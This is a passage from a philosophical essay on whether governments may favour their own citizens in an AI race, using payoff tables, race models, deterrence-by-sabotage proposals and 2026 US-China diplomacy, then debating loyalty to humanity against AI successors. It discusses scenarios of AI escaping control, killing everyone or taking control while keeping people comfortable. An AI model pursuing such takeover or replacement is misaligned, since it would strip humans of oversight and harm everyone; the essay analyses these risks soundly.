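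Thomas Pogge makes the same distinction. He allows a government to put compatriots first when it decides whom to help, which is a positive duty. But he denies that foreigners have a weaker claim not to be harmed unjustly, which is a negative duty, because special ties can add to what people owe each other without reducing what they owe everyone else. Otherwise people could escape their duties to outsiders by forming a club. Goodin pointed out that international law already treats cross-border pollution this way.

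Pogge's distinction separates the two ways in which racing hurts a rival's people. A country that wins a market with a better product makes its competitors poorer without wronging them. Perhaps the same is true of a country that wins the AI race and doesn't abuse its victory. The added risk of catastrophe is different because it could kill people. Suppose a government ignores the prize that foreigners would lose but counts the danger to them in full. In the main example, each citizen still gains 0.032, while each foreigner loses 0.040 from the danger alone. The loss to foreigners narrowly outweighs the gain to citizens even if the rival is only as large as the racing country, and it does so by a wide margin once the rest of the world is counted.

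### Parfit and Mogensen on grave harms

If Parfit is right that special relationships don't matter when people inflict grave harms, a government may not give less weight to the foreigners whom racing would kill, though it may put compatriots first when it builds hospitals. Mogensen compares this to the philosopher Simon Caney's Scope Restricted View, on which people may discount future costs and benefits but not future violations of human rights. A supporter of Pogge could likewise discount costs and benefits abroad but not violations of human rights there.

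Mogensen rejects Parfit's claim and uses a trolley case to show why. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many philosophers think she may turn it. But if the one person were her own child, she would have much stronger reasons not to, and turning it might well be wrong. Mogensen adds that Dante put people who killed their relatives in a special place in hell.

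Mogensen is right that the relationship matters in this case, but it makes harming the child worse without making it any better to harm a stranger. To support racing, his case would have to involve a mother who turns the trolley away from her own child and onto a stranger. Lange thinks partiality may sometimes justify something like this, but that view is much more controversial. Most people would understand why the mother did it, but many would still think she had no right to choose the stranger's death.

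Even that case is too favourable to racing, because in the AI race the government's own citizens are also on the side track. The extra five points of risk fall on Americans and foreigners alike, and if Mogensen is right, a government has an especially strong reason not to inflict that risk on its own people. The calculation for citizens treated a death that the government helps to cause as no worse than any other death. A loyal official who thinks it is worse should not agree to race merely because citizens would gain on balance.

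Mogensen also suggests that the ban on harm may give little protection to people in the distant future, because today's policies affect who will exist, and someone who owes her existence to a policy may not have been harmed by it. This doesn't support racing now, because most victims of a catastrophe in the near future are already alive and would be worse off than if the government had held back.

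### Racing as self-defence

A supporter of racing can reply that a country has a right to defend itself, and that self-defence sometimes endangers innocent people. Suppose an air force shoots down a bomber that is about to destroy a city, although the wreckage may fall on a village across the border. Most people would allow this if there were no safer way to stop the bomber and the danger to the village was small compared with that to the city.

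Racing has trouble meeting both conditions. Better security at laboratories and limits on chip sales are safer ways to keep a rival from winning, and governments haven't exhausted them. The danger to outsiders is also large. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, five extra percentage points of risk mean about 390 million expected deaths outside the United States and 17 million inside it. In the example, racing spares an expected 61 million Americans from living under a rival's domination. That is about six expected foreign deaths for each American spared, and no army could defend an operation that killed foreign bystanders at that rate to save its citizens from occupation.

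The result depends on the size of the added risk, which nobody knows. If racing raised the risk of catastrophe by only a hundredth of a percentage point, expected deaths abroad would fall to about 790,000, while an expected 65 million Americans would still escape domination. Many people would accept that trade if a tyranny were likely and nothing safer would prevent it. So someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to escape human control can favour racing without undervaluing foreigners' lives. But a government that says it is racing for this reason should be able to explain why it thinks the added risk is so small.

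Foreigners might also agree to take the risk. Several NATO members host American nuclear weapons, which makes them targets, because they think the alliance protects them. Some of them might accept a more dangerous AI race so that a democracy wins. But Germany can't consent on behalf of India or Kenya, and most of the people racing would endanger live in countries without such an alliance.

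## How loyalty on both sides can leave both worse off

The case for racing leaves out how the rival may respond. The rival government also has citizens to protect, so its officials can use the same argument to justify racing. If both governments race for the sake of their own people, both peoples may end up in more danger than if neither government had cared so much about coming first. Parents can face the same kind of problem, and the philosophical argument about it begins with them.

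### Two parents and two children

In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) asked whether people could fail to achieve their moral aims because they all followed their morality. In the simplest of his cases, later included in his book *Reasons and Persons*, two parents can't communicate, and each can save either his own child from a small harm or the other's child from a larger one.

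Suppose the small harm is a broken finger and the larger one a broken leg. Each parent makes his own child better off by preventing the broken finger, whatever the other parent does. But if both do this, both children break a leg, whereas if each had prevented the other child's broken leg, both children would have broken only a finger.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by making a certain choice, whatever the other does, but if both make it, they end up worse off than if neither had. In the usual example, two selfish prisoners inform on each other. Parfit's parents aren't selfish, but they end up in the same situation because each cares most about his own child.

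Common-sense morality, in Parfit's sense, requires people to give priority to those they have ties with, including their children, patients and fellow citizens. This gives different people different aims, so one person's success can get in the way of another's. Consequentialism gives everyone the same aim, so people who all succeed in following it can't work against each other in this way. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, explains that Parfit found self-interest, consequentialism and common-sense morality all self-defeating in some way, but thought that only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". A morality is supposed to be something that everybody can follow together, whereas the theory of self-interest is about what is rational for one person and was never meant as a code for a group.

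Real cases usually involve many people. The New York Review of Books mentions Parfit's example of peasants on overcrowded land, where each family does better by having more children, but all of them do worse if every family has more. Parents who pay for tutors to win a place at a popular school can have the same problem. If they all hire tutors, the same number of children get in and all the parents are poorer.

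The Chinese philosopher Mozi made a related argument in the fifth century BC. He imagined a man who is leaving for a dangerous war or a distant country and must ask somebody to look after his parents, wife and children. The man can choose someone who cares about other people's families as much as his own, or someone who cares only about his own. Mozi thought even a man who scoffed at impartial concern would choose the first. He also argued that nobody would attack another state if people cared about other states as they do about their own.

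The traveller's partiality gives him a reason to want other people to be impartial, but not to be impartial himself. His family would do best if everyone else were impartial and he were not. Each of Parfit's parents is in the same position, so neither can solve the problem alone.

### Parfit's revision and the objections to it

Parfit proposed revising common-sense morality. When all children would be worse off if every parent put their own first, parents should ideally all do what is best for everyone's children. In practice, a parent should do this if she believes that enough others will for the participants' children to do better than if nobody had joined in. If too few will join in, she may go on putting her own child first. Mogensen's global collectivism, on which everyone now alive can share reasons of partiality, would support a similar rule for the whole living generation.

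Defenders of common-sense morality can reply that its aim is for people to act rightly. If each father protects his own son, both have done their duty, so the morality has succeeded even though both boys have broken legs. Parfit agreed that it achieves this formal aim, but thought that was not enough. A morality that requires a father to care about his son's leg also gives him the aim of keeping it unbroken, and he would have achieved that aim if both fathers had acted differently.

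A better objection is that much of common-sense morality consists of rules. These can require a father to feed his son, keep him out of danger and tell him the truth without requiring him to make the boy's life go as well as possible, so two fathers can often both follow them without getting in each other's way. The revision also does less to reconcile common-sense morality with consequentialism than Parfit hoped, because people may still favour their own children whenever this isn't self-defeating. But we don't need to reconcile the two theories to work out when loyalty backfires.

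Promises solve the simplest cases. If the parents could talk, each could promise to protect the other's child, and under common-sense morality, each would then be obliged to keep that promise. The problem remains when people can't communicate, are too numerous to reach an agreement, or don't trust each other. Governments can easily talk, but they often have good reason not to trust what other governments tell them.

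### Two loyal states

The example of a single country deciding whether to race can be extended to two countries that decide at the same time. As before, victory is worth 1 to an average citizen, losing 0.6 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if both countries hold back, 10% if one races and 15% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, each country has a 50% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a country that races alone has a 70% chance. If both hold back, for example, the expected value for a citizen is 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.76.

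| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | A gets 0.76, B gets 0.76 | A gets 0.648, B gets 0.792 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 0.792, B gets 0.648 | A gets 0.68, B gets 0.68 |

Racing is better for A's citizens whether B holds back (0.792 instead of 0.76) or races (0.68 instead of 0.648). The same is true for B, so two governments that care only about their own people will both race, and each citizen will get 0.68 instead of 0.76. Neither country is more likely to win than if both had held back, but the risk of catastrophe is three times as high. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the extra ten percentage points of risk mean an expected 34 million American and about 140 million Chinese deaths.

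This is Parfit's problem with citizens in place of children. A government that gave a foreigner at least 29% of a compatriot's weight would hold back whatever its rival did. Two such governments would leave each citizen with 0.76, so both peoples would be better off if their governments gave foreigners a little more weight. But one such government facing a rival that cared only about its own people would leave its citizens with 0.648, the worst result in the table. A loyal official can therefore want both governments to be more impartial and still have no reason to make only their own government more impartial.

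Small changes in the assumptions produce a different problem, or none at all.

| Risk if neither, one or both race | Value of losing | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice for a loyal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 15% | 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.792 | 0.648 | 0.680 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5%, 10%, 15% | 0.8 | 0.855 | 0.846 | 0.774 | 0.765 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |
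| 5%, 10%, 14% | 0.78 | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.761 | 0.765 | Do the same as the rival |
| 5%, 15%, 20% | 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.612 | 0.640 | Do the same as the rival |

If losing is worth 0.8, there is no dilemma, because each country serves its citizens best by holding back, even if its rival races. A government that races anyway either has misjudged the stakes or is racing for something other than its citizens' welfare.

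In the last two rows, each country wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Political scientists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each may race because it fears that the other will. In the third row, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 45% likely to do so. In the fourth, where a country loses more by holding back alone, the threshold is about 70%.

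### Formal models of a race

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains how the model works. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

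The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this enmity, and it equals one minus the value of losing. When two teams know each other's capability, the leader can choose a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity (or 1, if that is smaller). Suppose the lead is 0.2 and losing is worth 0.6, so enmity is 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make trying to win worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower does better by holding back. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake it.

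If losing were worth 0.8 instead, the same lead would let the leader be completely safe. The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead makes caution possible, but it also shows that making defeat less terrible can have the same effect. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger. To their surprise, they also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. The model doesn't let teams make agreements or respond to each other over time, so it describes what happens when diplomacy has failed.

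*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the option for developers to commit in advance to giving away much of any enormous profit. This weakens the incentive to race, and many developers would gain by joining. Countries could make a similar promise, but courts that can enforce a company's contract may have no power over a country with superintelligence.

The length of the race also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need many rounds of work to reach their goal, and following safety procedures takes extra resources and slows them down. If the goal is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, but what each developer prefers conflicts with what is best for everyone only under some conditions. The model therefore doesn't support regulating every race. However, it is a poor guide to extinction, because the danger in the model falls only on the developers who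 take the risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a disaster that hits everyone and reaches a much bleaker result. Competitors race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is", though most people would expect them to stop if the possible disaster were big enough. A country that expects its rival to launch a dangerous system anyway can't escape the disaster by waiting, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice.

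The two-state example contains a milder version of this reasoning. If a second racer added nothing to the danger, a country whose rival was racing would always do better to race too, provided that winning was even slightly better than losing. But this applies only to a country that expects its rival to race. If neither has started, the size of the danger is still an excellent reason for both to stay out of the race, and each has a reason to persuade the other that it won't start.

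Other work is more hopeful about self-interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model mathematically how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it, arguing that racing increases several risks, that supporters may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

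That last argument is the strongest one against racing alone for a value of 0.792. A government keeps that value only while its rival does nothing. If the rival finds out and responds, the government ends up with 0.68 instead of 0.76, so before supporting a race, a loyal official needs a good reason to think the rival will be slow or unable to respond.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to this kind of proposal. They suppose, as its supporters do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous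 for the country that starts it, for three reasons.

1. **War.** If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A country that feared a nuclear reply might still try a limited attack with hacking or conventional weapons.
2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The military advantage would be decisive only if the system improved very fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control.
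3. **Tyranny at home.** Whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country as well as its enemies, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could race without a serious risk of war if its adversaries didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win. But supporters of racing can't count on adversaries misunderstanding the stakes, since they assume that governments are well informed. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. And adversaries would think they could still win only if the race were close, in which case the country that started it could easily lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

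This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because they think superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance. It is much weaker against officials who want American companies to sell more AI than Chinese companies do. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they are right depends on how large the extra dangers are. If losing is worth 0.6, racing alone has to raise the risk of catastrophe from 5% to at least 13.6% before a country would rather hold back alongside its rival. If citizens thought defeat as bad as death, it would have to raise the risk above 32%. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, and nobody can measure the chance of a pre-emptive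 attack. Their three dangers make a trust dilemma more likely, but a government terrified of its rival may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another from making a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear war. Rivals would start with spying and hidden interference and move on, if necessary, to cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

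In the two-state example, sabotage that always wiped out a racer's lead but left the extra danger would reduce the value of racing alone to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is less than the 0.76 from mutual restraint, so neither country would want to start racing. Even a 45% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter them.

B's threat of sabotage is both believable and dangerous because carrying it out could benefit B's citizens. Suppose B sees A racing. B's citizens get 0.68 if B joins the race, and 0.72 if it holds back and its sabotage works. B's government would therefore do better by them to attack as long as the chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe was below about 5.6%. Loyalty would again lead a government to put both peoples, and everyone else, at serious risk.

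Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, because a government knows when missiles have been launched. It may not know whether a large data centre is training a dangerous system or a translation service. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence. A country that attacked too early could start a war over a harmless project, while one that waited for proof might act too late. If governments could agree on what was forbidden and how to check for it, sabotage would be more credible as a last resort, but they would also have most of what they needed for a treaty.

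### What a loyal government has reason to do

A government can escape a prisoner's dilemma only by changing the choices that both countries face, not by being more loyal or more clever than its rival. The most direct way to do this is a treaty with inspections. Suppose both countries agree to hold back, and if one is caught cheating, the other starts racing too, which removes the cheater's head start. Cheating is then worth 0.792 if undetected and 0.68 if caught. If inspectors have more than about a 29% chance of catching a cheater in time, each country's citizens do better if their government keeps its word.

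That requirement is surprisingly low, but it rises when people fear defeat more. If losing is worth only 0.2, inspectors need about a 66% chance of catching a cheat. Penalties such as sanctions would lower the figure, but it would be higher if a cheat could keep most of the head start after being caught.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that inspections have worked when a weapons project looked very different from civilian activity and was not tied into the rest of the economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. This is the weakest part of their argument, because companies now train their most powerful models for commercial use, in the same kinds of data centres that serve ordinary customers. An inspector can find a huge data centre from its power supply alone, but it is much harder to tell what its chips are computing. Inspections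 that could tell might also give away secrets or show an enemy where to attack.

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams become more reckless when they learn how close the race is. Inspectors could avoid giving a country's rival that information by reporting only whether the country was keeping to the limits.

A government can also change the stakes. In the main example, raising the value of losing from 0.6 to 0.8 removes the dilemma, so the promise Aschenbrenner wants America to make to China would help both countries if China believed it. The most useful promises would be ones both sides could start carrying out now, before either has won.

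A loyal government is right to hold back without an agreement only in some cases. As the calculation for a single country showed, holding back makes sense when defeat would not be much worse than victory or when the country is already far ahead. It also makes sense when the rival is likely to hold back in response, as a frightened rival might in a trust dilemma.

Even in a close race, a government can delay one large training run for a month to see whether its rival will do the same. The delay gives up only part of the country's lead, and the government can end it if the rival speeds up. Parfit's revised morality asks for similarly conditional restraint, since it tells people to help each other's children only when enough others will.

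### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk, although they haven't agreed to slow down. At their September summit they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised a meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump's administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the talks are only about systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published nearly identical accounts of the agreement.

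US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions about the differences" between them. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

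After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This could make an accidental war less likely, which matters if a race makes both countries nervous. But the agreement doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with their competition. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had just tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

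In terms of the two-state example, the talks have hardly changed the payoffs, because neither country loses anything under them by racing. But inspectors would need shared testing methods, and officials who know each other may find it easier to tell an accident from an attack. Trump has ruled out going much further for now, although he acknowledged in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

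Britain has asked for more. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
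- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham is particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and he offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute in testing models. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

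Independent checks would do more than any other part of the compact to help countries out of a prisoner's dilemma. Burnham's proposal does not yet limit development or set a penalty for breaking the agreement. Checking whether a company manages its risks well is also different from checking whether a government is secretly racing, but inspectors would learn how to check governments by checking companies.

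Britain has a good reason to seek an agreement even if it cares only about its own citizens. It is unlikely to win the race, but a catastrophe would kill British people too. If a future without catastrophe is worth 0.8 to them whoever wins, they get 0.76 if America and China hold back and 0.68 if both race. No outcome of the race would help them, so Britain doesn't face the two leading countries' dilemma. It has also chosen to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense for rules that only the leading countries' companies need to follow, but a domestic law on testing would protect British citizens a little in the meantime and give Burnham something to show other governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December,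 and Burnham has promised that the institute will publish proposed international standards before then.

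## Loyalty to humanity when AI could replace it

A treaty between America and China would protect people in both countries from a shared danger. Some philosophers think people can be loyal to humanity as a whole, much as they are to a country. So far this loyalty has made little practical difference because humanity has had no rival, but AI could become one.

The clearest test of loyalty to humanity is a case in which AI replaces humans without harming anyone now alive. Suppose AI systems become conscious, govern well and look after people kindly. People gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of AIs. The last human dies contentedly in 2200, and trillions of happy AIs carry on. Anyone who adds up welfare impartially should welcome this outcome. A mother's special obligations to her daughter also give her little reason to object, since the daughter has a long and safe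 life. Yet many people would think it a disaster, and partiality towards humanity may explain why.

### Barnett on the preference for our own species

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI partly for the sake of living relatives, argued in 2025 that the usual case for delay depends on partiality toward humanity. That case relies on the longtermist claim that extinction would destroy nearly all future value. Barnett accepts the claim for an asteroid strike, which would leave nobody to build a civilisation. But AIs that killed or overpowered humanity could build one themselves. If they were conscious and lived well, an impartial utilitarian would have no clear reason to prefer a human future.

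Barnett agrees that killing everyone now alive would be terrible, but questions the much larger loss that longtermists see in extinction. He compares replacement by AIs to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive also dies and others take their place. In his view, valuing the species above its members resembles a nationalism that values the nation above the people who live in it.

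To show that most people care little about the species, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, but new humans replace them. Barnett expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but this shows only that there are limits to what they would endure to preserve humanity. A fairer test would offer everyone the same 100 good years and ask whether humans or aliens should come next, and I think few parents would be indifferent.

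His comparison with ordinary generations also leaves out that generations overlap. Parents raise the people who will replace them and usually die before them, whereas an AI takeover would kill the children too.

### What an AI future might be worth

People who replied to Barnett online doubted that AIs would matter morally. A thermostat acts as if it prefers a certain temperature, and a plant grows towards the light, but neither has any welfare. Barnett answered that arguments about AI risk already depend on AIs having preferences of some sort. They do, but a chess program plays to win without feeling anything, so an AI might be able to take over the world and still have no welfare.

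Other critics expected AIs to care about the wrong things. People share genes and a culture with their grandchildren, so they will probably share many values too. Barnett replied that developers train AIs on human writing, and that an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than ours, so an impartial person should suspend judgement. Human values may also drift. In a dialogue in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Robin suggests that values could change to any degree, while Katja thinks that some core values, such as valuing happiness, have stayed much the same.

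The impartial case for delay can hold despite considerable doubt about whether an AI future would be worse than a human one. If an AI future would be worth half as much on average, human extinction would destroy half the future's value instead of all of it. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety would then do as much good as saving 50 lives, down from 100. Even if an AI future were worth 99% as much, the $100 would save the equivalent of one life, 40 times what the same money achieves when spent on bed nets. But if an AI future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human one, its average value is the same as a human future's, and this part of the case disappears.

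An impartial person would still have a reason to wait. Humans who keep control can study whether AIs are conscious and hand over power later if that seems best, but AIs that replaced humanity and turned out to feel nothing might not bring it back. So Barnett is wrong if he thinks only a preference for our own species could justify delay, though he allows that someone could construct a different utilitarian argument. He is right that the usual argument needs a premise about the value of AI lives.

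One critic accepted the charge and said that he valued human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett did not object to this as a personal preference, but denied that it was impartial. A defender of special obligations can agree that the preference is partial, but must still show that it is legitimate.

### Williams's "human prejudice"

Bernard Williams, whose account of ground projects supports partiality to family, defended partiality to humanity in his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that human beings matter from their own point of view, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which they could matter or fail to matter. In his view, people who put human beings first need only mean that humans are "more important to us".

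The philosopher Peter Singer calls this speciesism, a bias towards one's own species that he compares to racism. *Science and Speciesism* lists Williams among the minority of ethicists who have defended some version of it. Williams thought the two attitudes work differently. Racists who had to justify themselves rarely stopped at "he's black", but made false and self-serving claims about intelligence or character. People who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, however, send help without needing a further reason.

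Singer would replace humanity as the basis for moral concern with properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because people prize them, then humanity should count too, since people also prize it. If they count because a world that contains them is simply better, a critic like Singer is again relying on the cosmic point of view.

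He also criticized the idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thought anyone who really felt all that suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer objected that the observer would feel the world's happiness too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that no sane person could bear so much pain, whatever pleasure came with it. Singer's position is stronger, because a doctor who would collapse if she felt all her patients' pain can still see that each patient's pain matters equally.

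Williams's last example is the most relevant to AI. He imagined benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. Animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them, but these aliens can argue. They would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate with them, and others would resist in humanity's name. Williams then supposed that the aliens wisely concluded that the universe would be better without us. People who had given up all partiality to humanity might have to agree. Williams wrote that the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

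An AI that could govern better than people would be much like Williams's aliens. Williams makes a good case that resisting it could be an ethical choice and not just a failure of reasoning. But soldiers in unjust wars have also been asked which side they are on. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that some group loyalties are admirable and others are not, so loyalty to humanity needs a justification too. *Bernard Williams A Reminiscence* adds that loyalty to one's kind can't plausibly justify the range of harmful practices towards animals that Williams presumably wanted to defend.

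### Whether the comparison with racism holds

Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist at Oxford, thinks Williams failed to separate the human prejudice from racism. A racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no other. Savulescu also changes the example so that the people in the burning building are permanently unconscious. Far fewer of us would then send every available fire engine, which suggests that we mainly value persons, meaning beings with capacities such as self-awareness. Grau replies that our practices show humanity matters to us as well. For example, we don't eat our dead, although a corpse has no such capacities.

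Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines that half the population turns out to be made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects few people would mind. Grau answers that people's everyday idea of a human being has little to do with biology, and would include their silicon neighbours. This makes loyalty to humanity less arbitrary but also less exclusive, because if silicon neighbours count as human, a robot that grew up in a human family might too.

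The comparison with racism is weakest before any conscious AIs exist, because racism wrongs existing people and declining to create our successors wrongs nobody. The comparison becomes much stronger once such AIs exist. A law that allowed owners to torment conscious AIs because they weren't human would look much like the laws that protected slavery. Williams's own reasoning also suggests this, because he thought it a mark of prejudice to treat other people merely as a problem about how "we" should treat "them", and AIs, unlike animals, can answer us.

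### Whether people have a special obligation to humanity

Natural duties are owed to all persons, including any who aren't human, so they differ from duties owed to all human beings. The two kinds are hard to tell apart as long as every person we deal with is human, but we would owe conscious AIs only the first kind.

On Scheffler's account, humanity can ground special obligations only if belonging to it is a relationship worth valuing. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, try to show that it is, using two conditions from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. The members of a group must have a shared history, and that history must have produced something good. A former SS soldier's tie to his comrades fails the second condition because their shared history is evil. A clone of a man's wife would have all her good qualities but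 fail the first condition, because she would have no history with him. Pugh and his co-authors think humanity meets both conditions, because only humans took part in the history that produced our distinctive abilities, and that history has given us science, art and a great deal of welfare.

Humans do share a history, but a nurse in Norway and a herder in Mali share it only in a very thin sense. An AI that had worked beside the nurse for 30 years might share more of her history than the herder does. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016) concedes that Scheffler doubts whether his own account extends to humanity.

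They also treat the resulting partiality as weak. A rescuer who can save only one person from a fire may choose a human over an equally benevolent alien, but she should save the alien over a permanently unconscious human. They still think people could be permitted, up to a point, to save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation.

Keller's account offers even less support for loyalty to humanity, because a conscious AI could have as much value and need as a human stranger. Williams's account of projects offers more. Pugh and his co-authors describe human culture as a joint enterprise that gives individual lives some of their meaning, and Scheffler's infertility example suggests that many people's projects depend on that culture continuing. But projects mainly ground permissions, so they can justify refusing to build a successor, however splendid, without obliging anyone to work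 on preventing one.

### People, descendants and culture

Loyalty to humanity can mean loyalty to the people now alive, to any human descendants they have, or to their culture and practices. AI could allow one of these to survive without the others.

| What happens | People now alive | Human descendants | Culture and practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and pursues goals of its own | Die early | None | Lost |
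| AI kills everyone but carries on their culture | Die early | None | Continue without people |
| People stop having children and AIs take over peacefully | Live out their lives | None | Continue if the AIs value them |
| AI takes control but keeps people comfortable | Survive without power | Survive without power | Continue only as far as the AI allows |

Special obligations are strongest towards the people in the first column. The second column is harder, because nobody can wrong descendants who never exist, although living people may have a stake in having them. AIs might inherit what is in the third column, which matters a great deal to some people. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it reasonable to keep a valuable thing even when a better one could replace it, and said we have an additional reason to preserve human beings, "that they are us". A family may keep a battered dining table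 because of the conversations they had around it, but they would not feel the same about a museum keeping it after they had died.

### Whether AIs would be our children

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He says that humans now pass on behaviour mainly through culture, and that we are giving AIs our tendencies towards love, laughter, law and inquiry. He adds that evolution favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because people living in space might one day dominate it.

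In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defends "descendant" as a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection. On this definition, a novel can be its author's descendant, and so can a pebble that someone has kicked into motion, though not a very valuable one. Readers rightly replied that he hadn't explained why anyone should care about descendants in this sense. A novelist doesn't owe her books what she owes her daughter, and we don't have a duty to promote something just because evolution tends to favour it. Hanson's own test also counts against an AI takeover. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants", and an AI that killed our children would fail that test.

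The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a better reason for the comparison. He argues that our moral relation to conscious robots would be more like that of parents to children than that of strangers to each other, according to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015). We would have a special obligation to them because we had made them. This is plausible, but the obligation would begin only once the robots exist, and parents can have a duty to care for a child without having to give the child control of the household.

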